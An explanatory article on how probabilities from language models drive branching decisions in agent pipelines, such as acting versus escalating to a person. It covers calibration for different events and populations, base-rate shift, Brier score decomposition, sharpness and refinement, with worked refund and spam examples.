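# Calibration and informativeness of language-model probabilities in agent decisions

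## What is a branch in an agent pipeline, and what does the probability do there?

A language model is a program that reads text and produces words that plausibly follow it. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, such as settling a customer's complaint or fixing a software bug. At many of those steps the agent could do more than one thing next, and a common way to choose is to compare a probability with a fixed number. For example, if the estimated probability that the agent has decided a refund request correctly is 97%, the software carries out the decision, but if it is 60%, the software asks an employee first. Engineers build agents this way because language models make mistakes, sometimes confidently, and few firms have the staff to check everything an agent does.

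### Agents and pipelines

A few years ago, language models mostly answered one question at a time. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a language model inside an agent breaks a goal into a plan, calls outside tools, retrieves documents, keeps a memory and works through many steps, often while exchanging messages with other agents. A run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last.

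A tool here is ordinary software, such as a web search, a calculator or a payment system. The model can only write text, so the program around it has to run the tool. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model receives the user's request and a description of each tool. In its reply, it can write a structured line that names one tool and fills in the arguments, such as an order lookup with an order number. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then makes another call or gives a final answer. A call has no effect until the program runs it, so it can be checked first.

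A pipeline is a set of stages that a developer sends each case through. A pipeline for refund requests might read the customer's message, look up the order, compare it with the shop's policy, propose a decision and carry it out. Language models handle some stages and plain code handles the rest. A branch is a point in the pipeline where the next step depends on a condition.

Every computer program branches on conditions. A bank's software declines a payment if the amount exceeds the balance, and it needs no probability because it can look up both figures. The conditions in an agent pipeline are often harder to settle. Spring (2026), which publishes a toolkit for Java programs, gives the example of a customer who asks for a refund because the left side of their new headphones is silent. The sample program asks a model three questions about this message: whether the customer reports a defect,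 which of four topics the message belongs to, and how satisfied the customer is. The program can't look up the answers, so a model has to judge them from the wording, and it will sometimes be wrong. If the probabilities that come back with the answers are any good, the program can use them to decide how far to rely on those answers.

### Where agents branch

OpenAI's product announcement *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the typical small decisions in a workflow as how to classify an input, where to route a request and which action to take next. Research papers and software manuals divide these decisions into finer categories.

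One much-studied branch is whether to answer or search. A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training, so some questions require a search, but many do not. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), current agents tend to call tools indiscriminately, even for questions the model could have answered alone, and the fees add up quickly when an agent makes dozens of such decisions in a session. The useful probability here is the chance that the model's unaided answer is right.

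Searching is one kind of tool call, and an agent deciding whether to call a tool has more than two options. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes four: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly, or state that the request is beyond the agent. The paper's labelling instructions forbid asking as a default, even though it looks like the cautious option. The correct label is the tool call if the assistant already has enough information to act, and the admission that it cannot answer if no realistic clarification would resolve the matter. The labels must also reflect the entire run, because an earlier tool result may already have supplied what a later message seems to lack.

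Another kind of branch chooses where to send a request. In an example from Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions*, part of the database company's manual, the model chooses between a tool for quantitative questions over tables, a search through policy documents, a scheduling agent, and `none` if nothing on the list fits. The model only returns its selection. The customer's application then invokes the tool, or falls back on something else if the result is too uncertain. The routes can also be two language models with different prices. NVIDIA's *Stage-Router Routing* describes a router that uses an expensive model for exploration, error recovery and hard reasoning, and a cheaper one for routine work. Apart from an optional classifier, the user configures only one setting, `confidence_threshold`.

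The branch with the most at stake is usually the choice between acting and escalating, which means passing a case to a person or a stronger system before acting. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, propose that the agent act on answers that score above a threshold and send the others for review. They contrast this with two ways of working without a probability. The agent can act on every answer, so that every wrong answer takes effect, or it can send every answer to a reviewer, so that it handles only as many cases as the reviewers can read. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares quotes for business customers, escalates between machines, using confidence scores to determine when one system delegates a decision to another.

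Escalation can also depend on factors other than probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for escalating if the probability of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend without approval. Under that rule, a purchase over the limit goes to a person even if the probability of success is 0.999. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) relies even less on the model's output. Signals from the routing stage can propose a handover to a person, but a fixed policy in code, which tracks clarifications and handover requests so far, decides whether to make it.

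Finally, an agent partway through a run can continue, change its plan or stop. Lin and colleagues point out that agents make some mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly, so a confidence score for the final answer arrives too late to prevent them. A decision to stop therefore needs a confidence estimate made during the run, using only the steps so far.

### The gate and its threshold

A gate is a rule that picks the branch by comparing a probability with a threshold, and the threshold is the probability at which the gate switches from one action to another. For the choice between acting and escalating, three lines are enough:

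```
p = probability that the proposed decision is right
if p >= threshold: carry out the decision
else:              escalate to a person
```

With the threshold at 0.95, a case with p = 0.97 goes through and a case with p = 0.60 goes to a person. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first line. A gate that chooses between answering and searching has the same form, except that p is the probability of a different event.

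A gate with a poorly chosen threshold can make bad decisions even when the model's scores are good. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha 2026, written with Hamel Husain) gives an example in which a model has to flag records of conversations where an agent made an error. Suppose the model gives every faulty record a score of 0.40 and every sound one a score of 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates the two groups perfectly, but the usual default of 0.50 catches none of the faulty records. Saha and Husain have noticed people using that default without checking it. With real data, the scores of the two groups overlap, so a lower threshold catches more faulty records but also raises more false alarms.

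The right threshold depends on what the user wants from the gate. *LoMASA* sets each threshold to the smallest value at which no more than 10% of accepted decisions are wrong, measured on cases with known answers. Alves and Vermeersch also start from a required accuracy for the automated answers. A firm might instead weigh the cost of a wrong action against the cost of an employee's time.

Alves and Vermeersch observe that a gate treats the score as the probability that a decision is correct. If the scores are accurate in that sense, the decisions that pass a threshold of 0.95 have an expected accuracy of at least 95%. If decisions with a score of 0.97 are right only 80% of the time, the code still runs exactly as before, but the threshold no longer guarantees that accuracy.

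### A number for the code, or a choice by the model

In the three lines above, the model only supplies a number, which the program uses to make the choice. The newest source of such numbers is the decision model, which returns one of a set of predefined answers with probabilities and generates no text. The program needs to read very little. When Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked OpenAI's decision service whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals, the reply was a single line with a type, a name and a probability of 0.0. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its decision model, Jev, promises probabilities that "your code can branch on, sort by, and route with".

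The engineer still has to know which number the gate uses. In one of Snowflake's examples, the model classifies a document as an invoice and returns a probability of about 0.996 for that label. The same reply also gives a confidence of about 0.976, which reflects how the probability is spread over all three possible document types. Snowflake warns that the two values are not interchangeable. A gate with a threshold of 0.98 would accept this document if it used the probability but reject it if it used the confidence.

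Many branches have no such gate. The model writes either a tool call or a question to the user, and the surrounding program executes whichever it finds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, argue that everything an agent does involves an implicit decision about whether to escalate. When it calls a tool, sends a reply or commits a change to a program, it has chosen to go ahead without asking for guidance. They describe this choice with the same mathematics as a gate, in which the agent estimates its chance of being right and escalates if the estimate falls below a threshold. But here nobody sets the threshold explicitly. Both it and the estimate are inside the model, and an observer sees only the action. Researchers therefore have to test a model on many cases to find out where it switches from asking to acting.

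*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tests three settings in which the developer grants or withholds this freedom. In the first, the model receives a description of a web-search tool and decides whether to use it. In the second, the harness, meaning the program that surrounds the model, gives the model the question without the tool. In the third, the harness forces a search and the model writes the query. The two forced settings need no probability because the developer has fixed the branch for every case. A gate in code falls between letting the model decide and fixing the branch, since the developer sets the rule but the probability varies from case to case.

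When code controls the branch, the action follows from the probability and a threshold, so an engineer who is unhappy with the results can examine each separately and change the threshold without touching the model. When the model chooses for itself, its action may not match whatever degree of belief it has, and there is some evidence of such a mismatch. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* trains a simple classifier to predict whether a tool call is necessary from a model's hidden state, the internal numbers that the model computes as it reads a question. The classifier predicts this well, but the model's own decisions about calling tools make poor use of the same information.

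### A thousand refund requests

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests. For each one, it proposes to pay or refuse, and the pipeline then either carries out the decision or escalates it to an employee. Later checks find that 900 of the proposed decisions were right and 100 were wrong.

The gate needs a probability that the proposed decision is right. An estimator is whatever produces that probability, such as a language model, a decision model or a formula. Two estimators are available. Estimator A returns 0.90 for every case, while estimator B returns 0.99 for 800 cases and 0.54 for the other 200.

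| Estimator | Probability returned | Cases | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1,000 | 900 |
| B | 0.99 | 800 | 792 |
| B | 0.54 | 200 | 108 |

Both estimators are calibrated, but only B can be used to choose a branch. A probability in a gate has to be both calibrated for a stated event and informative about it. It is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction p of the cases given probability p. It is informative if the event happens at different rates among cases given different probabilities.

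## Calibrated for which event, and over which cases?

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In 1920, Hallenbeck sorted 123 forecasts of rain by their stated probability and counted how often it rained in each group. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) reprint the resulting table in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field. After the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, it rained 7 times, or 23%, which is about right. After the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, it rained 8 times, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat low. This check doesn't work on a single forecast, because an 80% forecast may have been good even if the day stayed dry.

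The statistician Philip Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the definition of calibration that researchers on agents still use, with frequencies counted over a long run of forecasts. In symbols:

```
P(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p     for every p that the forecaster uses
```

Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the vertical bar means "among the cases where".

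Dawid's main theorem shows that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run if they learn each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, add that without such feedback this expectation holds only under further conditions. Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for the theory of rational belief, because real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, yet a coherent forecaster would have to dismiss any evidence of their own miscalibration. Oakes (1985) pointed out that for any forecaster one can construct a world in which the forecasts are miscalibrated. A forecaster's certainty of being calibrated is therefore no evidence of calibration, which has to be checked against outcomes.

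Before counting, one has to decide what Y is and which cases to include. The formula leaves both open.

### Which event?

Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that even "rain" has to be defined, because someone must choose how much rain counts and over what area. In machine learning, the event is usually "the model's prediction is correct", but ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* explains that calibration can be defined for any event. At a branch in an agent pipeline, at least five events are plausible choices, and each requires different records.

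| Event | What one has to find out in order to count it |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | The true answer |
| The tool call is needed | Whether the agent would be wrong without the call and right with it |
| The action is safe | Whether the action caused harm |
| The whole task will succeed | How the task stood after the last step |
| A reviewer would agree | The reviewer's verdict, whether or not it was right |

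These events often occur together, so people can easily mistake a probability of one for a probability of another. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to each of 1,000 proposed refund payments, and later checks find that 970 of them followed the shop's policy. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated for correctness. But in 40 of those 970 cases, a thief had taken over the customer's account and received the money, so only 930 payments were both correct and safe. The shop wanted at least 95% of its automatic payments to be safe, so it set the threshold at 0.95. All 1,000 payments pass the threshold, but only 93% are safe. Better calibration for correctness can't help because it is already perfect.

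A similar gap appears when the records come from reviewers. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 decisions are right, and a hurried reviewer approves all 900 and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. A model that returns 0.95 for every case is then calibrated for the reviewer's agreement, although only 90% of the decisions are right. The 0.95 is more useful for deciding whether to send a case to this reviewer, since the review would change only 5% of decisions, but the shop needs the 90% to decide whether to pay without any review.

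A gate that chooses between answering and searching can rely on the probability that the unaided answer is right only if searches usually find what is missing. Suppose that probability is 0.60 for a question about a company's unpublished sales figures. A gate with a threshold of 0.80 triggers a search, which finds nothing, and the answer still has a 0.60 probability of being right. The gate should instead use the probability that a search would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

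Success at one step also differs from success at the whole task, since an agent can recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. Lin and colleagues point out that even success at a step has no obvious definition, because whether a step achieved its purpose may depend on what happens later. Their formal results hold for any fixed definition, but the definition determines which event the probability describes.

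### More than two options

Many branches have more than two exits, and the model then returns a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish three definitions of calibration for such lists:

- Confidence calibration concerns only the option with the highest probability. Among cases where that probability is 0.8, the option is right 80% of the time.
- Classwise calibration makes the same demand of each option separately, whether or not it came out on top.
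- Multiclass calibration concerns the whole list. Among all cases with the list 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, the three options are right in 70%, 20% and 10% of cases.

With only two options, the three definitions are equivalent. With three or more, a model can pass a weaker test and fail a stronger one. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that classifies what is in front of it as no creature, a person or an animal. Suppose it always returns 0.9 for no creature, 0 for a person and 0.1 for an animal. If 90 out of 100 scenes are empty and the other 10 contain a person, the model has perfect confidence calibration because its top option is right 90% of the time, even though it gave a person zero probability in all 10 scenes that contained one.

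Classwise calibration would expose that failure, but it has a gap of its own. Vaicenavicius and colleagues show this with six different lists of probabilities, and three are enough. Suppose a model sorts 30 refund requests into pay, refuse and investigate:

| Stated probabilities (pay / refuse / investigate) | Cases | Pay was right | Refuse was right | Investigate was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
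| 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The top option always has probability 0.4 and is right in 4 cases out of 10, so the model has confidence calibration. It also has classwise calibration. Paying has probability 0.3 in the first 20 cases and is right in 6 of them, or 30%. In the last 10 cases it has probability 0.4 and is right in 4. The same holds for refusing and investigating. Yet every list is badly wrong. In the first row, the software would choose to investigate and be right 4 times out of 10, whereas paying would be right 6 times. It would also allow for a 30% chance that refusing is right, although refusing is never right in that row.

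The definitions can't be strictly ranked from weaker to stronger. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 cases in which a model is classwise calibrated but not confidence calibrated. In the 20 cases where the model gives its top option a probability of 0.4, that option is correct only 35% of the time.

Confidence calibration is nevertheless the most common of the three, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), and the only one that can be checked if a model reports just its top probability. The review warns that it may not be enough when the action should also depend on less likely outcomes with severe consequences. Multiclass calibration, however, takes a great deal of data to verify. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that distinguishing a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated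 can require a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of options. For a gate, it is usually easier to ask a yes-or-no question about the one event that matters, such as "is this a case for investigation?", and check the calibration of that answer.

### Over which cases?

Even for a fixed event, calibration depends on the cases. TypeSafe AI advertises calibrated probabilities from its decision model, Jev. In September 2026, shortly after Jev's release, Molas (2026) used this dependence to challenge that claim in *Jev can't be calibrated*. Two companies can define spam in the same way but receive different mixes of messages. For the same message and prompt, Jev returns the same probability to both. If messages with that probability are spam at different rates in the two companies, the probability is miscalibrated for at least one of them.

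The error can be large. Suppose half of firm A's messages are spam, but only a tenth of firm B's. Suppose also that spam looks the same at both firms, as does legitimate mail, so 14% of spam and 6% of legitimate messages score 0.70 at either firm.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 500 | 100 |
| Legitimate messages | 500 | 900 |
| Spam with a score of 0.70 | 70 | 14 |
| Legitimate messages with a score of 0.70 | 30 | 54 |
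| Share of spam at that score | 70% | 21% |

The score is exactly right at firm A. If firm B deletes every message with this score, it expects 30% of them to be legitimate, but 79% are.

The same result follows from a formula. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). To move a probability to a new set of cases, multiply its odds by the odds of the new base rate and divide by the odds of the old one:

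```
old odds   = 0.70 / 0.30                            = 2.33
new odds   = 2.33 × (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.50 / 0.50)   = 0.26
new p      = 0.26 / (1 + 0.26)                      = 0.21
```

Researchers call this label shift or prior shift. The base rate changes, but the cases within each class look the same as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a medical classifier during an outbreak, when the same symptoms should lead to a higher probability of the disease because more people have it. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that an engineer can move the threshold instead of correcting every probability. To flag messages that are more likely spam than not, firm B should set the threshold on the original score at 0.90.

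This correction requires knowing the new base rate or estimating it, which is the subject of *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). The original score must also have been calibrated for the old cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that any error in that score stays the same size in log odds after the correction, though it may grow or shrink as a probability. The formula also fails if the messages themselves differ, for instance because spam sent to a hospital imitates patients and spam sent to a games company imitates players.

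A provider might calibrate its model over all its customers' messages together. If we pool the two firms' messages, 168 have the score in question, and 84 of those are spam. A model that returned 0.50 for these messages would be calibrated over the pool but miscalibrated at both firms.

The better reply to Molas is that the two firms needn't send the same prompt. Firm B can write that about one in ten of its messages is spam, and a model that uses this information properly will return 0.21. Molas's argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes identical inputs. A good description of the setting should therefore help, but the model may ignore it. Molas cites posts in which Jev gave a probability of 0.92 that a fair coin lands heads, although the prompt stated that the coin was fair. This evidence is anecdotal, but there is older research on the same weakness. According to *CogBias* (2026),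 a 2024 study found that GPT-4, by now an old model, neglected base rates about as often as people do. Earlier work cited there found less neglect when the prompt gave counts, such as 100 out of 1,000, instead of percentages.

Even a model that handles base rates perfectly can only use what the firm tells it. A base rate doesn't show how firm B's spam differs from other firms' spam, and few firms could describe the difference in words. Firm B also has to label a sample of its messages to learn its base rate, and it could use those labels to correct the scores directly, as Molas recommends.

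The set of cases an agent handles can change even when the customer stays the same. Lin and colleagues note that a probability stated at step 20 applies only to runs that reach step 20, and that this group becomes smaller and its makeup changes as runs get longer. Changing an earlier stage of the pipeline can also change the set of cases. If a new filter settles the easy refund requests before they reach the gate, the remaining requests are harder on average, and probabilities that were calibrated last month may now be too high.

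### What does the probability of a single case mean?

A gate acts on one case at a time, but calibration is defined by frequencies in groups of cases. The proposed decision on a particular refund request is either right or wrong, and the request has no true probability of its own for a good model to find.

If it does, calibration can't identify it. Both estimators in the earlier example of a thousand refund requests were calibrated, yet for 200 of the requests one returned 0.90 and the other 0.54. Vaicenavicius and colleagues observe that a problem typically has infinitely many calibrated models. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) describes a similar situation in medicine, where valid methods assign very different risks to the same patient.

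Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. Dawid returned to it in *On Individual Risk* (2014), asking how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. We could use the death rate among all men of Sam's age, or only those who smoke, or we could also account for diet and exercise, and each group gives a different answer. Adding every known fact doesn't settle which group to use, because the group shrinks until only Sam is left. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) traces the problem to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn and reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's view that essentially every interpretation of probability faces some version of it.

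Dawid already avoided the problem in the 1982 paper by comparing forecasts with outcomes rather than with true probabilities. A model can still fail this test. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that we can't measure an individual probability, but we can measure the average over a large group, and if the model's average for that group doesn't match, the model is wrong. The 2014 paper makes the test stricter by requiring calibration in every subgroup identifiable from the forecaster's own information. In the limit, this determines the individual probabilities almost completely, but only relative to that information, and usually nobody can compute them.

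*The calibration question* (1984) objects that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event. That is a serious objection for someone facing a single, unrepeatable decision, but it has less force for a gate that handles thousands of requests, because its owner mostly cares about the total. Höltgen treats predicting totals as the purpose of probabilities in general, and says that calibration tells us how many events will occur but not which ones.

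Past calibration is reasonable evidence about that total, provided the new cases resemble the old ones. Höltgen calculates that if a method's stated probabilities are off by 0.2 on average over a whole population, at most about 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an error smaller than 0.05. A firm that checks 500 randomly chosen cases is therefore unlikely to mistake such a method for a calibrated one. The calculation does not apply if the sample comes from last year's customers and the gate serves this year's.

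The number of wrong decisions is enough to predict the total loss only if all mistakes cost the same. Höltgen proves that expected gains and losses add up to the actual total if the probabilities are calibrated within each group of cases that have the same stakes. Calibration over all cases together doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a shop's agent makes 1,000 refund payments, each with a stated probability of 0.97 of being correct, and exactly 30 are wrong. 990 of the payments are for $20 and 10 are for $5,000. The shop expects to lose 3% of the money paid out, or about $2,100. But if all ten large payments are among the 30 mistakes, it loses $50,400. The shop has to check calibration on large refunds alone before it lets the gate approve them.

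## How can a calibrated probability tell an agent nothing?

Estimator A returned 0.90 for each of the thousand refund requests, and it was calibrated because 900 of the decisions were right. The same trick works for any event. A constant prediction equal to the base rate b, which is the share of all cases in which the event happens, is always calibrated:

```
Every case has the stated probability b, so the cases "given probability b" are all the cases.
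P(Y = 1 | stated probability = b) = P(Y = 1) = b
```

The proof uses no information about the individual requests. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) call a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day "well-calibrated but clearly useless". A gate that receives the same probability for every request picks the same branch every time.

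A constant confidence can look calibrated by accident, even if nobody has matched it to the base rate. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025 that answers questions about pictures. On each of two tests, all 2,000 of its answers had a confidence of at least 0.9. It was right 55.6% of the time on the first test and 91.1% on the second, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.443 on the first and 0.087 on the second. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would have let every answer through on both tests, though someone who saw only the second might think the confidence was nearly good enough to use.

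### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both calibration and informativeness. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation.

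Take all the cases with the same stated probability p, and let q be the share of them in which the event happens. A share q of these cases has a squared error of (1 − p)², and the rest have p². The average for the group is:

```
q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²  =  p² − 2pq + q  =  (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
```

Now average over the groups, giving each a weight w equal to its share of all cases. The average of q is the base rate b, so the average of q(1 − q) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (q − b)². Therefore:

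```
Brier score  =  Σ w(p − q)²   −   Σ w(q − b)²   +   b(1 − b)
                miscalibration    resolution        uncertainty
```

Miscalibration is the average squared distance between each stated probability and how often the event happened when the estimator stated that probability. (Most papers call this term "reliability", although a high value is bad.) Resolution is the average squared distance between those frequencies and the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no estimator can change it.

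For the refund requests, uncertainty is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Estimator A has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its Brier score is also 0.09. Estimator B, which returned 0.99 for 800 cases and 0.54 for 200, has no miscalibration either, but it does have resolution:

```
resolution   =  0.8 × (0.99 − 0.90)²  +  0.2 × (0.54 − 0.90)²  =  0.0324
Brier score  =  0 − 0.0324 + 0.09  =  0.0576
```

B therefore removes 36% of the uncertainty. Four fifths of its resolution comes from the 200 doubtful cases, because 0.54 is much further from the base rate than 0.99 is.

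Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that miscalibration and resolution are also differences between Brier scores. Replacing every stated probability with the event frequency in its group lowers the Brier score by exactly the miscalibration. The resolution is how much lower the corrected probabilities score than the base rate does. One can therefore remove miscalibration afterwards, given enough cases with known outcomes. Zhu and Ebert point out in a guide to checking weather forecasts that no such correction improves resolution. A correction can change A's 0.90 to any other number, but all thousand requests will still get the same number.

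The base rate is easy to beat, and Siegert recommends comparing an estimator with the best forecast available without it. In an example with European summer temperatures, he uses the same decomposition with a different score. The forecasts' measured resolution falls from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees when he compares them with a simple projection from the previous year's temperature instead of the long-run distribution. Agents have similarly simple baselines. In experiments with four models, Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

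### Extreme numbers and good rankings

Sharpness is how widely the stated probabilities spread, whether or not the spread is justified. Suppose estimator C returns the same numbers as B, 0.99 for 800 requests and 0.54 for 200, but chooses at random which requests get 0.54. C is exactly as sharp as B, but the decisions in both of its groups are right about 90% of the time. Its spread therefore adds miscalibration without the resolution that B had, and C scores worse than the constant.

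Discrimination is how well the numbers rank cases in which the event happens above cases in which it doesn't. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher number than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose estimator D returns 0.60 for all 900 right decisions and 0.40 for all 100 wrong ones. Its ranking is perfect, yet its Brier score is the worst of the four:

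| Estimator | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.50 |
| B: 0.99 or 0.54 | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.0576 | 0.90 |
| C: B's numbers at random | 0.0324 | 0 | 0.1224 | 0.50 |
| D: 0.60 if right, 0.40 if wrong | 0.1600 | 0.0900 | 0.1600 | 1.00 |

A gate with a threshold of 0.95 would send all of D's cases to an employee. The developer can fix this by replacing D's 0.60 with 1 and its 0.40 with 0, which lowers the Brier score to zero. Changing C's probabilities can't fix it, because the best correction turns it into A.

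Resolution also differs from discrimination. If D returned 0.40 for the right decisions and 0.60 for the wrong ones, its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0, but its resolution would stay at 0.09. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) explains this by separating forecasting into sorting the cases into bins and assigning a number to each bin. Resolution depends only on the sorting, while AUROC also depends on the order of the numbers, and calibration also depends on their exact values.

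Estimators with similar calibration can differ a lot in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.04 for both signals, with no detectable difference between them, but agreement had more than twice the resolution. The comparison is rough because the pooled results for the two signals come from different sets of questions.

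The word "sharpness" has different meanings in these papers. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that some writers use it for the resolution term. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses it for the average variance of the outcomes within each group, where smaller is better.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

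Calibration alone is too weak a standard, and sharpness alone is too easy to fake. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes combining them by maximising sharpness subject to calibration. The paper studies forecasts of continuous quantities such as wind speed, and it motivates the principle with a simulation in which four forecasters each make 10,000 forecasts. One knows the current state of the atmosphere and uses it perfectly, another ignores it and always issues the long-run distribution, and the other two make deliberate errors. A standard calibration check gives nearly identical results for all four, so it can't identify the best forecaster.

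For yes-or-no events, a calibrated estimator has p = q in every group, so the variance of its stated probabilities equals its resolution. The sharpest of several calibrated estimators therefore has the lowest Brier score. Without the calibration requirement, maximizing sharpness would mean rounding every probability to 0 or 1.

Gneiting and colleagues define sharpness as concentration, so a forecast of 0.99 is sharp because it puts nearly all the probability on one outcome. For calibrated yes-or-no forecasts, concentration is equivalent to spread, meaning how much the forecasts vary, because the stated probabilities must average to the base rate and some can move closer to 1 only if others move down. The two can differ for miscalibrated forecasts, as with the picture model, whose confidence was close to 1 but hardly varied between answers.

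In 2007, it was a conjecture that the principle always leads to the best possible forecast. Bröcker gives a partial answer. Of all the forecasts that can be computed from an estimator's output, the one with the best expected score replaces each number with the frequency of the event when the estimator gives that number. This holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, which is a penalty that is lowest on average only when the forecaster states the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule, since a group's penalty in the derivation above is smallest when p = q.

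### Which of two calibrated estimators is better?

DeGroot and Fienberg compare calibrated forecasters by refinement. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if we can imitate the second by adding noise to the first one's numbers. The imitation must stay calibrated and use each probability as often as the second forecaster does, but it needn't match that forecaster day by day. Estimator B is more refined than A because we can imitate A by replacing all of B's numbers with 0.90, but we can't imitate B from A's numbers, which don't show which 200 cases are doubtful. The least refined calibrated forecaster always gives the same probability, and the most refined gives only 0 or 1 and is always right.

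The appeal of refinement is that it doesn't depend on what the forecasts are for. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, reports that anyone offered a choice between two calibrated experts should prefer the more refined one, whatever decision they face and whatever its costs. The drawback is that many pairs can't be ranked at all. Suppose estimator E returns 1.00 for 500 refund requests, all of them decided correctly, and 0.80 for the other 500, of which 400 were decided correctly. E is calibrated, but neither B nor E is more refined than the other:

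| Threshold | Cases that pass with B | Cases that pass with E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800, of which 8 are wrong | 500, none wrong |
| 0.995 | none | 500, none wrong |

B has higher resolution than E (0.0324 against 0.01), but a firm that needs a threshold of 0.995 can use only E. Resolution summarizes the distribution of probabilities in a single number, and other scoring rules summarize it differently. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts in which one does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but not under a different proper rule. The choice between such forecasts has to depend on the cost of each kind of error.

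Two modest estimators can also contain more information together than either does alone. DeGroot constructs an extreme example with two experts who only ever state 0.25 or 0.75. Scaled to 1,600 cases, it looks like this:

| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Cases | Event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 900 | 900 |

Each expert is calibrated. For example, expert 1 states 0.25 in 400 cases, and the event happens in 100 of them. But anyone who sees both numbers can predict every outcome, because the event happens exactly when the experts agree. Averaging the two numbers would hide this pattern and give 0.25 to 100 cases in which the event always happens. Real signals are unlikely to interact so strangely, but DeGroot and Fienberg point out more generally that averaging calibrated forecasts can produce a forecast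 that is not calibrated.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster that always gives the same probability must know the base rate to be calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even without knowing the base rate.

Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can work out the next forecast, then send rain if it is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, as *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains. The forecaster can avoid this by randomising, for instance by announcing 30% or 60% with equal chances. Nature knows these chances but has to choose the weather before seeing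 which number comes up.

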